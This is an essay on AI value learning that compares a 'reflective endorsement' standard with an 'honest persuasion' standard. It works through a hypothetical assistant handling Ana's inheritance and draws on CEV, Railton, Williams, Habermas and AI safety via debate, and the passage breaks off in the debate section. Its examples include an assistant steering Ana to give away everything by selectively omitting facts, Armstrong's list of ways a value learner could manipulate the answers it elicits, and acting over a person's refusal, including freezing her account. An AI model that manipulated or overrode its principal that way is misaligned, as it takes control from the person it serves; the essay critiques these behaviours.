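# Endorsed on Reflection or Open to Honest Persuasion: Two Targets for AI Value Learning

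## The two standards and how they differ

Value learning research tries to build AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, and then act on it. Nobody knows how to write down everything a person cares about in a form a machine could follow, and small errors in such a list can lead to bad outcomes once a capable system pursues it. Learning the list from people seems more promising, but it leaves open what would make the system's decisions on a person's behalf right. One possible answer is that the person would endorse the decision after thinking it over well. A weaker one is that somebody could bring the person to endorse it by persuasion that isn't malicious. The two answers agree on many everyday decisions, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

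### From choices to decisions

A value-learning system starts with a record of someone's behaviour, such as what she bought, which of two drafts she preferred, and how she answered the system's questions. It fits a model to that record. The model is often a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it, and the system then picks the actions it expects to score highest. One well-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning, works out from a person's actions what goals she must have had, as *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains for lay readers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the goals are given and the system works out how to act.

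Much of that work aims only at imitation, which at best makes the system as good as the person it copies. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a more demanding project, in which the system learns what people care about and then achieves it more competently than they could.

Suppose Ana has inherited a house and some savings from an aunt. She has never owned property and finds it all exhausting, so she lets an AI assistant decide what to do with both. The assistant has years of her purchases, messages and ratings to go on, but almost none of that data is about houses.

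One reason not to have the assistant simply follow Ana's choices is that people choose on bad information. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but disappoint him, and he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. A system that learned only from Fred's choices would conclude that he likes box A.

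People also change their minds, sometimes several times in a few hours. The narrator of *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* rates escamoles highly, lowers the rating in disgust on learning that they are ant larvae, then adjusts it again on hearing that they are very healthy. After thinking it over, the narrator decides that the disgust isn't worth endorsing. A learner's estimate of the narrator's values would depend on when in this sequence it stopped updating.

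People's answers also depend on how they are asked. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, uses the example of the trolley problem. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into a person than to pushing a person in front of it, though the two cases have much the same structure. What a system learns about someone's ethics could therefore depend on which version it presented.

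A model can learn the wrong lesson even from sensible choices. If Ana always banks at the small branch on the corner, she may care about local business or she may dislike walking. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) gives a model examples in which a deeper value and a shallow preference go together, then separates them to test which one the model carried over. A model that always follows the deeper value scores 1, and one that generalises only the shallow preference scores 0.

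More data of the same kind won't fix all this. A reply in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that a system needs a good model of people's mistakes to do better than they would themselves. The data doesn't label which choices are mistakes. The two standards can be read as rival ways of adding those labels. Under the first, Ana's mistake is whatever good reflection would correct, and under the second it is whatever someone could talk her out of by honest means.

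### The definitions

Write *s* for Ana as she is today, *d* for a decision, and E(*s*, *d*) for "a person in state *s* endorses *d*".

A reflection procedure, *r*, specifies the information, time, help and surroundings that Ana would have while she thinks. Call the Ana who comes out at the end *r*(*s*). Then:

*d* meets the **reflective standard** when E(*r*(*s*), *d*).

This standard depends on *r*, and proposals for *r* vary considerably in ambition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's idea, describes people who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, understand themselves perfectly, and have better self-control. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests a more modest version, with a safe and supportive place to think, other people to talk to, some help from the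 AI, and no other powerful force influencing the result. The assistant has to predict what Ana would say if she went through such a process, but she doesn't need to actually go through it.

For the persuasion standard, let M be the set of admissible messages, and write *s* + *m* for the Ana of today just after she has heard message *m*. Then:

*d* meets the **persuasion standard** when there is some *m* in M such that E(*s* + *m*, *d*).

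What belongs in M is usually described as "non-malicious", but that term is imprecise because malice is a motive. An assistant might sincerely believe that Ana ought to give her money away, and steer her towards doing so by choosing what to tell her and when. She would end up with nothing, even though the assistant bears her no ill will. An assistant may also have no real motive. Armstrong lists ways a sufficiently advanced value learner could shape the answers it gets, none of which requires a wish to hurt anyone: it could question people when they are tired, use ambiguous wording, or choose hypothetical cases that produce the response it wants.

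Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgement, and an M that rules out only malice allows a lot of it. A usable M therefore probably has to depend on how the message affects the listener, not just on the speaker's motive. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish people who were convinced by the reasons from people who changed their minds in some other way. The forum post *balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats* draws a similar line between following an argument that seems sound and having an idea trigger some exploit in the brain, and it suggests screening arguments for the second effect before anyone hears them.

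The definition also requires only that "there is some" message that works, so a different message can work for the opposite decision. If the assistant tells Ana about the roof, the damp and the price of a new boiler, she agrees to sell. If it tells her about rents on the street and the pear tree her aunt planted, she agrees to keep the place. Everything in both messages can be true. Selling and keeping then both meet the persuasion standard, so it doesn't help the assistant choose between them. A more skilful persuader makes this worse. If, for every decision, some admissible message would win Ana over, the standard excludes nothing.

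The reflective standard avoids this only if *r* leads to a single verdict, which is a large assumption. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, commenters worry that someone who hears moral argument A but not B may settle on different life goals from someone who hears B but not A. The same problem arises if *r* is defined only as "Ana considers the arguments", without specifying which arguments or in what order.

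One could patch the persuasion standard by asking for more than a single successful message. Arbital suggests this approach with the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper might work out what she would ask for after learning about preference reversals and her own circular tastes. But if the answer varies wildly with how the helper explains the idea, Arbital advises falling back on something simpler, such as letting her pick her own toppings. Requiring that a person's yes doesn't depend much on the explanation is far stricter than requiring that some explanation gets a yes, and it is no longer the persuasion standard as defined above.

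### Ana's four decisions

Since a decision can meet either standard, both or neither, there are four cases.

| | Some admissible message would convince Ana now | No admissible message would convince Ana now |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana would endorse it on reflection** | Selling the house | Repaying her estranged brother |
| **Ana would reject it on reflection** | Giving everything away | Staking the lot on one spin of a roulette wheel |

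Selling the house is the easy case because it meets both standards. The repairs would use up the savings within a few years, and Ana doesn't want to live there. A page of figures is enough to persuade her to sell, and she would reach the same conclusion after a year of careful thought.

It takes the assistant one evening to persuade Ana to give all the money away. It accurately describes what the money could do for people in desperate need, with names and photographs, and Ana, who is generous and still a bit emotional after the funeral, agrees. The assistant doesn't lie, but it doesn't mention that her lease runs out in the spring or that she has no pension. On reflection, Ana would give away a good deal of the money, but she would be appalled at having given away all of it.

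The brother paid Ana's rent for two years when she was a student, but they later fell out badly. Today Ana refuses to hear anything good about him, and each argument that she owes him something makes her angrier. If she had two quiet years, some distance from the quarrel, and the job of going through her aunt's letters, she would want to pay him back and would be embarrassed that it took so long. The assistant could truthfully tell her this, and for some people that would be enough. Ana replies that, in that case, her future self can pay him.

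The roulette wheel fails both tests. No honest argument would get Ana to agree to it, and neither would any amount of reflection. The number of decisions that fail both tests depends on who is doing the persuading, though, and there might be none if the assistant is skilled enough at honest persuasion.

### When reflection fits into a message

Let R be the set of decisions that meet the reflective standard, and P the set that meet the persuasion standard. Ana might come to see that a decision was right even though nobody could explain it to her now, so R need not lie inside P. It does when, for every decision in R, M contains a message that leads today's Ana to the verdict she would have reached through *r*. Such a message exists if *r* adds only facts and arguments that fit into a conversation Ana will sit through. It also exists if Ana defers to her better-informed self as soon as she hears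 what that self thinks.

Many stock examples of reflection are of this kind. In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks for orange juice, the fridge holds only lemonade, and you bring lemonade because that's what the friend would want if they had seen the fridge. You could have told the friend this in one sentence. In another example, a person wants revenge on the Capulets until someone talks with them at length about what revenge does to civilisations. This example of reflection is plainly also an example of someone being talked out of something.

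Yudkowsky's own account goes well beyond these. He suggests that extrapolating someone means approximating what would happen if you gave them new knowledge, had them sit and think for a year, and looked at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. Part of what reflection provides is experience, and part is time for anger or grief to wear off. Ana can't get either from a well-organised briefing.

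He also measures the gap by what he calls distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before the wish became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Decisions at short distance fall in P almost by definition, and those at long distance fall outside it. Whether decisions at medium distance fall in P depends on how long a message may be. If M includes a ten-year course of study, almost any reflection counts as a message, but the person who finishes the course is hardly Ana as she is now. The persuasion standard differs from the reflection standard only if messages are short enough that she is still recognisably the same person at the end.

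The LessWrong thread *Why are we not starting to map human values?* contains an early and unusually clear statement of the contrast. One participant claims that a working extrapolation device would produce moral answers that people would never have thought of but would definitely prefer once they saw them. Another asks why anyone should expect an "unaltered me" to endorse such proposals, given how poorly what people endorse, what they desire and what they "actually want" match. The first participant replies that nobody ten thousand years ago would have predicted bread, beer or automobiles, and people now like all of them. The sceptic agrees that people like them, but notes that people like many things they don't endorse. The sceptic then distinguishes the plans that would maximise our values if carried out (A) from the plans we endorse when somebody explains them to us (B). The sceptic is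 prepared to believe that A and B overlap, but declines to guess whether a method good enough to find anything in A would be less likely to find something in both.

B is more demanding than P. A plan must survive an explanation to be in B, but it is in P if even one admissible pitch the persuader can think of would succeed.

### Licence and veto

Suppose the assistant has established that it could convince Ana of something. On the **licence reading**, that is sufficient for the assistant to go ahead. On the **veto reading**, it is necessary but not sufficient. The assistant may do nothing that it couldn't convince her of, and a decision that passes this test still needs some further reason in its favour.

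Ana's cases show how much the choice between the licence and veto readings matters. The licence reading permits giving everything away. Taken literally, it even lets the assistant make the transfer while Ana is asleep, without the evening's conversation, because the standard requires only that she *could* be brought to endorse it. The veto reading does not by itself permit this. Its characteristic failure is to leave the brother unpaid for as long as Ana stays angry. The "there is some" problem also affects the two readings differently. Both selling and keeping pass the test, so the licence reading gives no help in choosing between them. This does no harm under the veto reading, where passing doesn't settle whether to act. If the assistant is very persuasive, both readings fail, because the licence permits everything and the veto blocks nothing.

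The veto reading is close to ordinary good manners. Yudkowsky says that a helpful human shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are unreliable at it and too fond of meddling in other lives "for their own good". If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the helper should accept his answer. This is stricter than the veto defined above, because Fred has rejected a real argument and the helper can't override him by claiming that a cleverer one might have worked.

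He changes the rule for machines. In his view, a genie that explained to Fred why his wish was dangerous, then granted it anyway because Fred told it to stop arguing, would be little better than a murder weapon. He proposes instead that an AI should be slow to act on a "yes" from people's distant, extrapolated selves and quick to heed a "no". This gives the veto to the reflective self, whereas the persuasion standard would give it to the present self.

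The present self has some say through what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a person who would inspect the predicted outcome before the system starts and decide only whether to go ahead or stop. He is uneasy about this check. He says that if Americans in 1800 had been shown the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there.

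## The case for what the person would endorse on reflection

Philosophers worked on the reflective standard long before AI researchers took it up. They wanted to know what makes something good for a person, given that people often want things that turn out badly for them. According to one family of answers, a person's good depends on what she would want in better conditions. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts and lists Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton as their main sources.

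### Fully informed desires and ideal advisers

In Brandt's 1979 version, a desire is rational if it would survive what he calls "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) glosses as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". According to Velleman (1988), the patient has to consider all the relevant information that is available, so she doesn't have to know everything. Murphy (1999) contrasts this with Sidgwick and Railton, who both require full information. Ana's wish to give away her whole inheritance passes Brandt's test only if she would still have it after taking in the facts about her lease and her missing pension.

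In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) pairs an actual person, A, with an idealized version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. A+ reports what he would want to want, or to seek, if he were in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself as A+. A's good is, roughly, "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

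Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would help. He would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even knowing how little Lonnie will enjoy them.

The extra step matters because A+ and A need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but he may well want A to get some. A perfectly rational Ana could keep her savings in an easy-access account without spending them. But if she knows how the actual Ana shops when she's unhappy, she might want the actual Ana's savings somewhere harder to reach.

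Michael Smith's version adds a demand for agreement between people. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) restates the view he published thirty years earlier. What is desirable for me is what a counterpart of mine, whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism, would want as my adviser. The beliefs must be free of ignorance and error, and the desires must fit together and respond to a vivid picture of what they are for. Smith also required everyone who met these conditions to converge on the same desires, because otherwise what is desirable would depend on personal quirks. He now thinks this approach fails, and tries to rebuild the view from what it takes to be an agent. A reflective standard for one person, as in the case of Ana's house, can do without the convergence.

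### From a theory of the good to a target for AI

Suppose that at the end of the evening when the assistant described all those people in need, Ana tells it to send them everything. What the assistant should do next depends on what it is supposed to align with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates, and the last column of the table applies each one to Ana.

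| Target | The AI does what... | Ana's assistant that evening |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I tell it to do | Sends every penny, including Friday's rent |
| Expressed intentions | I mean it to do | Sends the inheritance and leaves her wages alone |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour shows I prefer | Finds years of small monthly donations and gives on that scale |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | Works out what she would give with the lease and pension in view |
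| Interests | is objectively best for me | Secures her housing and old age first |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | Applies a principle about what people owe to strangers and to themselves |

Revealed preferences are the natural choice for a system that learns from behaviour, but Gabriel objects to them on several grounds. People prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how other people live, and some of these are malicious. People who have never had much may come to want very little. Behaviour is also reliable evidence only about choices people have actually faced, and Ana has never inherited anything.

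Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning. Gabriel doesn't think this is enough, because someone can know all the facts, reason flawlessly about how to achieve their ends, and still have cruel or self-destructive ends. He favours values instead, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, goes further than Gabriel's fourth row, because it lets a person's ideals correct her desires as well as her beliefs. Yudkowsky's formula begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". "Knew more" covers the diamond in the other box, and "thought faster" covers cases where another week of thought would turn up a simpler way to get the same thing. The formula then adds the condition that we were more the people we wished we were.

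In Yudkowsky's example for that clause, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he's doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, and the stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that murdering Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has all the relevant facts about Steve and has made up his mind.

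The remaining clauses mostly concern groups. The AI should imagine people who had "grown up farther together" and act where their extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and settled preference in 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one in 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Ana's assistant can ignore most of this, but it needs the clause that people's wishes should be extrapolated as they themselves wish, which gives Ana a say in which of her desires count.

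CEV directs an AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, rather than giving it a fixed list of values. Arbital illustrates the appeal with ancient Greeks who have to program a superintelligence. If they wrote down their values, the AI might fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. They would have a chance of escaping their mistakes if they used CEV instead. Arbital also warns that CEV is far too complicated to be the target for anyone's first advanced AI.

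### Why the reflected verdict should count

Railton argues that whether a want is sound or mistaken affects how a person's life goes. In his example, Lonnie's companion Tad has the same complaint but happens to want clear fluids, and drinks them. Tad feels better afterwards, while Lonnie doesn't. One explanation is that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Tad's *belief* that they fitted wouldn't explain the difference, because Lonnie could believe the same about wanting milk and still feel terrible.

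Under the reflective standard, Ana's lease counts whether or not anybody mentions it, just as Lonnie's dehydration does. The persuasion standard doesn't count unmentioned facts this way, which is why Ana's gift could pass it after a pitch that left out the lease.

The remaining objection is Gabriel's worry about people whose ends are bad. Railton accepts that unappetising things may really be good for some people, and says we should object to those things on moral grounds instead of pretending they couldn't be good for anyone. On this view, the reflective standard corrects a person's errors but doesn't guarantee that her ends will be good ones. An assistant that serves Ana's reflected wishes would still need a separate limit on what it may do to other people.

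Reflection also gives Ana a reason to distrust a mood. Railton describes someone who wants something but suspects that a few striking features of it have captivated her. If she learned that she would still want it with full information, she would worry less. If she became convinced that she wouldn't, she would count this against acting on the desire, even if the desire stayed just as strong. People tend to react this way when they find out, though Railton admits that neither reason nor logic may require it.

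Ana might think that she sees most clearly what money is for in the weeks after a funeral, and that by the summer she'll have lost that clarity. The best version of the reflective standard doesn't assume she's wrong. It discounts Fred's hatred because Fred himself thinks hatred is a bad reason to kill, and it should discount Ana's grief only if she would disown its influence in the same way. So the procedure would have to ask her about grief before it asks her about the money. If she stands by what she saw while grieving, the gift may be larger. It still probably wouldn't be everything, because her reason for trusting grief has nothing to do with the lease.

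The strongest argument for using the reflective standard in an AI is that the assistant can't change which decision is right by talking. The reflective condition, E(*r*(*s*), *d*), contains no messages, whereas under the persuasion standard, whether a decision is right depends partly on the messages the assistant could send.

LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition* makes the same point with a pill that would make you want to kill people. If you imagine taking it, you should conclude that the new you would want to do something wrong, not that killing would then be right. On this view, what is right for a person is determined by extrapolating the mind she actually has at a given moment, so later tampering with her mind doesn't change it. Railton reaches a similar conclusion by starting with Lonnie's body. Facts about his body make water good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's advice only reflects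 those facts, so persuading Lonnie that milk is better wouldn't change what he needs.

For this to work, the formula has to specify which version of Ana it uses. If *s* is Ana on the day of the decision, the assistant can spend a month influencing her and then extrapolate from the person she has become. Using *r*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is Ana before the assistant started, prevents this, but Ana may later change for good reasons of her own, and *r*(*s*₀) won't reflect those changes. The assistant can also still affect what is good for Ana by changing her circumstances, for example by letting her lease lapse, and it may predict *r*(*s*₀) incorrectly. But there is still a fact for its prediction to be wrong about, and getting Ana to agree to the gift doesn't make the gift right.

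### Building a reflection procedure for Ana

So far *r* has been only a symbol. Anyone applying it to Ana's gift would have to make a series of choices, several of which could change the verdict.

The version of Ana who reflects needs the facts that the assistant left out, and she needs to feel how much they matter. The pitch included names and photographs for only one side. A fair procedure would make it just as easy for her to picture herself at eighty without a pension.

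It isn't obvious how many of the facts we should assume the person knows. Suppose the charity will collapse in two years because of a fraud that nobody has discovered. Railton's A+ would know about the fraud, but Brandt's patient wouldn't. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* follows Railton in defining full alignment as making decisions we would agree with if we were fully informed, clear-headed and had the benefit of hindsight. This is a sensible definition of the right decision, because money sent to a doomed charity helps no one, however careful the donor was. But it is a poor test of the assistant's conduct, because nobody can fairly blame the assistant for missing an undiscovered fraud. Brandt's narrower requirement is a better guide to how much research the assistant should do.

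The order of the information may matter too. Worrying about her pension may seem petty and selfish to Ana if she sees the photographs first, whereas starting with the pension forecast may lead her to draw up a budget and ask what is left over. Railton suggests getting from A to A+ through many small changes in belief, but he admits that this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which is a "big 'if'".

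An assistant could check by predicting the outcome of Ana's reflection in many different orders. Suppose she keeps enough to live on in all of them, but the gift varies from a fifth of the money to two thirds. The assistant can then rule out giving away everything and let Ana choose the amount. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and he would have an AI leave options open where there is a lot of it. This example doesn't show how often different procedures would agree even this far.

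The reflecting Ana needs some months to pass as well as time to think, because even a thousand hours of thought on the night of the funeral would still be shaped by grief. The spring is a sensible minimum, because by then she will have had to look for somewhere to live. Thirty years is probably too long, because by then she may have paid off a flat and barely remember what renting was like.

The company a person keeps while reflecting also matters. Yudkowsky says that extrapolation shouldn't model the person you would become by making your decisions alone in a padded cell, because people grow up among other people and some of that influence makes them kinder. Ana could use a blunt friend and someone who understands pensions. She might also talk to one person who gave away a fortune and is glad, and to another who regrets it.

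The assistant is an awkward helper because it has already argued for the gift, and if it argues again during the reflection, its messages re-enter the formula through *r*. It would be safer to let it answer only Ana's questions. LessWrong rules out arguments that work by "hacking" the brain, with rotating spiral patterns as the extreme case, and uses conditions the person would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change the person's mind. Ana might accept a film that makes her cry but object to a countdown clock in the corner of the screen.

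Ana should reflect somewhere quiet, with no deadline and no fundraiser in the room. But comfort can also distort her answer. If somebody else pays her rent while she reflects, money may come to seem less important than it will be in the spring. A year of worrying about eviction, on the other hand, could make her meaner than she really is. Because no setting is neutral, she should know how hers affects her and allow for it.

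Ana could stop reflecting on a fixed date, which is simple but may interrupt her mid-thought. Stopping once her answer has held steady for a while seems better, provided she has kept meeting new considerations in that time. Some answers never settle. Yudkowsky uses "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. If Ana would resent having given the money and also resent having kept it, more reflection may only take her through the same objections again. Yudkowsky's rule for a young AI is that when spread and muddle get too high, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down in an orderly way, rather than guessing. For Ana's assistant, this would mean leaving the money where it is and telling her why.

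A designer may also be tempted to adjust the procedure and rerun it when it gives a strange answer. Arbital warns against doing this a dozen times with CEV, because the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The same problem arises if someone keeps changing Ana's imaginary friends until she gives the expected sum.

Finally, the verdict has to suit the actual Ana. After months of quiet and good advice, the reflecting Ana may have lost interest in nice things and be able to live happily on very little. If the assistant simply copied her preferences, it might give away money that the actual Ana will badly miss. To avoid this, the assistant should take Railton's extra step and ask what the reflecting Ana would want for the actual Ana, *s*₀, given *s*₀'s circumstances, temper and habits. The answer might be to sell the house, keep enough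 for rent and old age, give away a third now, and look again in two years. E(*r*(*s*₀), *d*) should therefore mean that *r*(*s*₀) endorses *d* as advice to *s*₀, not that she likes *d* for herself.

### The charge of paternalism

This argument may sound like an excuse for ignoring Ana. She has said what she wants, and the assistant replies that a wiser Ana would want something else, a claim that only the assistant can check. People who override others "for their own good" have often made the same argument.

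The defence is that the standard determines which decision is right, but not what anyone may do about it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A. If you knew this, you could advise him to ask for box B, or open both boxes and let him look. You could hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond to box A. You could also let him make the mistake so that he learns to be more careful. Fred's volition is the same in every case, but most people would feel very differently about a friend who explained the mistake than about one who destroyed the box.

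The assistant has a similar range of possible responses to Ana's gift. It could mention the lease or suggest waiting a week. It could decline to make the transfer itself and leave her free to do it at the bank. Or it could freeze her account. The judgment that she would regret the gift is a good reason to mention the lease, but it doesn't come close to justifying the freeze. Neither Brandt's nor Railton's account of a person's good implies that it would. They were explaining what is good for someone, and knowing that doesn't give a stranger authority over her money.

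The standard can also provide some protection, because it applies to the means as well as the end. In the case of the estranged brother, Ana would endorse paying him back on reflection. But "Pay him back from her account while she's still refusing" is a different *d*, and the assistant has to consider separately whether she would endorse that on reflection. She might well say that the debt was hers to repay, and that a machine repaying it behind her back would have taken away the one decent thing she could still do about the quarrel.

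Ana might also say, on reflection, that she wishes the assistant had gone ahead despite her refusal. In that case the reflective standard doesn't protect her refusal, and anyone who wants to protect it needs a further rule from elsewhere. A philosopher can treat what is right and what the system may do as separate questions. An engineer has to build that separation in, because a value learner usually picks whatever action scores highest, and if the score is simply "what Ana would endorse on reflection", nothing else limits what the system may do. Yudkowsky saw some of this danger. He thought that if people ended up living under their extrapolated volition, it should choose a small set of background rules that they could learn and understand, rather than optimise every detail of their lives. For Ana's assistant, the simplest rule of that kind is that it doesn't touch the money when she says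 no, however confident it is that she'll be grateful later.

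## The case for what the person could be honestly convinced of

A rule that the assistant leaves the money alone when Ana says no fits better with the persuasion standard, where the Ana who counts is the one in the kitchen, who is grieving, short of sleep, and has never owned a house. The rule doesn't follow from the reflective standard, because that standard puts the reflecting Ana in charge.

### Keeping the decision with Ana

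Ana can test an assistant's claim that it could convince her to sell by letting it try, whereas no one can check its claim that a wiser Ana would sell. Bridgers, replying to a critic in an online discussion, defines alignment partly by people's own judgments: something is a human value only if people actually hold it, and an AI's action fits human values only if people find it desirable. Bridgers grants that people can misjudge what their values imply, for example when time is short. That is a reason to give Ana another week and clearer figures, rather than to replace her decision with a prediction of it.

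The assistant can also test its claim by showing Ana the repair estimates and seeing whether she agrees to sell. If it has misjudged her, it finds out the same evening, whereas a mistake about what she would want after a year of reflection may never come to light, because she never spends that year reflecting. Her agreement would prove that a convincing message exists, but a refusal would prove only that this message didn't convince her.

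Even when the assistant has to predict, it has less to guess. It only has to predict how Ana will react in ten minutes, with one more page of information, and it has years of her messages to help. To predict what she would endorse on reflection, it would need to know how she would think after reading all her aunt's letters and making peace with her brother, and it has no messages from her in that state.

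These merits belong mostly to the veto reading. Under the veto, the obvious way for the assistant to show that it could convince Ana is to convince her. If designers require that, the assistant needs Ana's agreement before it acts, and she keeps the decision. Under the licence reading, the assistant can give the money away because it predicts that a speech would convince her, without ever making the speech. Ana then hasn't judged anything, the prediction is untested, and the approval that matters is that of a hypothetical Ana who heard the speech. Designers could require the conversation here too, but Ana's agreement would then be enough however one-sided the speech was, and she would still lose everything, though with her consent.

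The licence reading still has something in its favour. If a pipe bursts in the aunt's house while Ana is at the funeral with her phone off, the assistant should call a plumber. Hardly anyone would object, and the natural defence is that she would have said yes if it could have asked. She also handed over the house because she found it exhausting, so an assistant that stops to persuade her about every gas bill isn't helping. The licence also settles some cases that reflection may not. If a year of thought would leave Ana equally happy with two estate agents, the assistant is allowed to pick either.

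These cases are easy because Ana would say yes to almost any honest account of them, the sums are small, and she can sack the plumber. The persuasion standard requires none of this, since it is met if just one message out of thousands would persuade her. So the examples support a licence for minor decisions that Ana would approve however they were described to her, which is much narrower than the licence reading.

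### Reasons within reach

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a view about reasons that has the same structure as the veto. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motivations she already has. These include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires. Deliberation is not sound if it relies on errors of fact. In his example, a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin has no reason to drink what is in the bottle.

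Williams starts with the actual person and asks whether some route exists, much as the persuasion standard does. But his route doesn't have to fit into a conversation, and it can't depend on Ana wrongly assuming that she has somewhere to live. Ana shouts down every argument for repaying her brother, yet she cares about paying what she owes and may still have some affection for him. If careful thought could lead her from those motivations to repaying him, Williams can say that she has a reason to repay him tonight, even though no message would get her to agree tonight. If nothing in her motivations led there, he would say she had no such reason, though her critics could still call her ungrateful or hard.

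John McDowell replied that people sometimes come to see a reason through something more like a conversion than deliberation. Afterwards a person sees her situation correctly and recognises a reason that was there all along, although no argument starting from her old motivations would have led her to it. If Ana had stopped caring about her brother, two years away from the quarrel and a box of letters might change her in this way. The reflective standard can accommodate conversion because *r* may include experiences as well as arguments. The persuasion standard can do so only if a message causes the conversion, and in that case she isn't convinced by the reasons in the message.

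But recruits to a cult also believe they have started to see clearly. McDowell therefore needs a way to tell a correct view from a merely new one, as does any reflection procedure that allows conversion.

Philosophers disagree about what Williams's argument is and how good it is. Finlay (2009) claims in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that everybody has misunderstood it, and that it is perplexingly weak on the usual interpretations. A designer can still use Williams's condition without accepting that it is true of all reasons.

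The German social theorist Jürgen Habermas tests moral norms by a group's agreement rather than one person's. He holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a discussion where anyone may speak, anyone may question any claim, and only what he calls the unforced force of the better argument sways the participants. Like the persuasion standard, his test involves people talking to each other and somebody agreeing. It also resembles the reflective standard because the discussion is an ideal, free of rank, deadlines and tiredness, that real conversations only approach.

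Habermas also separates talking to reach an understanding from talking to get a result. When the assistant spends the evening on names and photographs, it is talking to get a result, even though every sentence is true. Habermas's theory concerns norms that bind many people, so it doesn't settle how Ana should spend her own money. But in a discussion that met his conditions, a friend taking part would have asked about the lease.

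### Giving the argument an opponent

The persuasion standard has no such friend, but it is easy to add one. A decision survives rebuttal when:

∃*m*₁ ∀*m*₂ E(*s* + *m*₁ + *m*₂, *d*)

In words, somebody can make a case for *d* such that, whatever anyone says against it, Ana still endorses *d*. If the advocate may then reply, the condition becomes:

∃*m*₁ ∀*m*₂ ∃*m*₃ E(*s* + *m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃, *d*)

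The pattern can continue for any number of turns. Pₙ is the set of decisions that pass with *n* messages, all admissible, so P₁ is the original set P.

Adding an opponent separates decisions that the original standard couldn't. The advocate for keeping the house cites the rents on the street and the pear tree. The opponent answers that roof repairs would use up the savings before the first tenant moved in, and the advocate has no good reply. When the advocate argues for selling, the opponent can bring up the pear tree, but the case still holds. The case for giving everything away fails as soon as the opponent mentions the lease. Leaving out the lease helped the assistant a great deal when nobody could answer, but it is a serious mistake when an opponent can point it out.

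An extra turn can make the test stricter or looser, depending on who gets it. If either side may stay silent, giving the opponent the last word can only hurt a decision and giving it to the advocate can only help, so everything in P₂ is also in P₁ and in P₃. The hope is that these changes shrink as both sides run out of things that would move Ana. Once it no longer matters who speaks last, she has heard the considerations that would change her mind and the best answers to them. That is a large part of what people mean by thinking something through. The exchange also helps with an old problem for *r*, which is who decides what arguments Ana hears, because the two sides decide and each wants to expose what the other left out.

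This could fail in two ways. If Ana clings to whichever case she hears first, either selling or keeping could survive every rebuttal, depending on which side speaks first. And the brother still doesn't get paid, because an opponent's arguments can't replace two quiet years. Extra rounds bring the standard closer to reflection only where reflection consists of hearing arguments.

Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes similar games that logicians have studied, in which an argument wins only if every attack on it loses, and an attack loses if some reply to it wins. The outcome matches what the pooled arguments support, provided the players make every relevant move available to them. Modgil also draws on the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who think reasoning evolved for producing and judging arguments with other people. People reasoning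 alone look for support for what they already believe, but they do better together if they share an interest in getting the answer right. The assistant making its pitch to Ana has no one to correct it in this way.

### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on very nearly this game. Two AI agents each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, but neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

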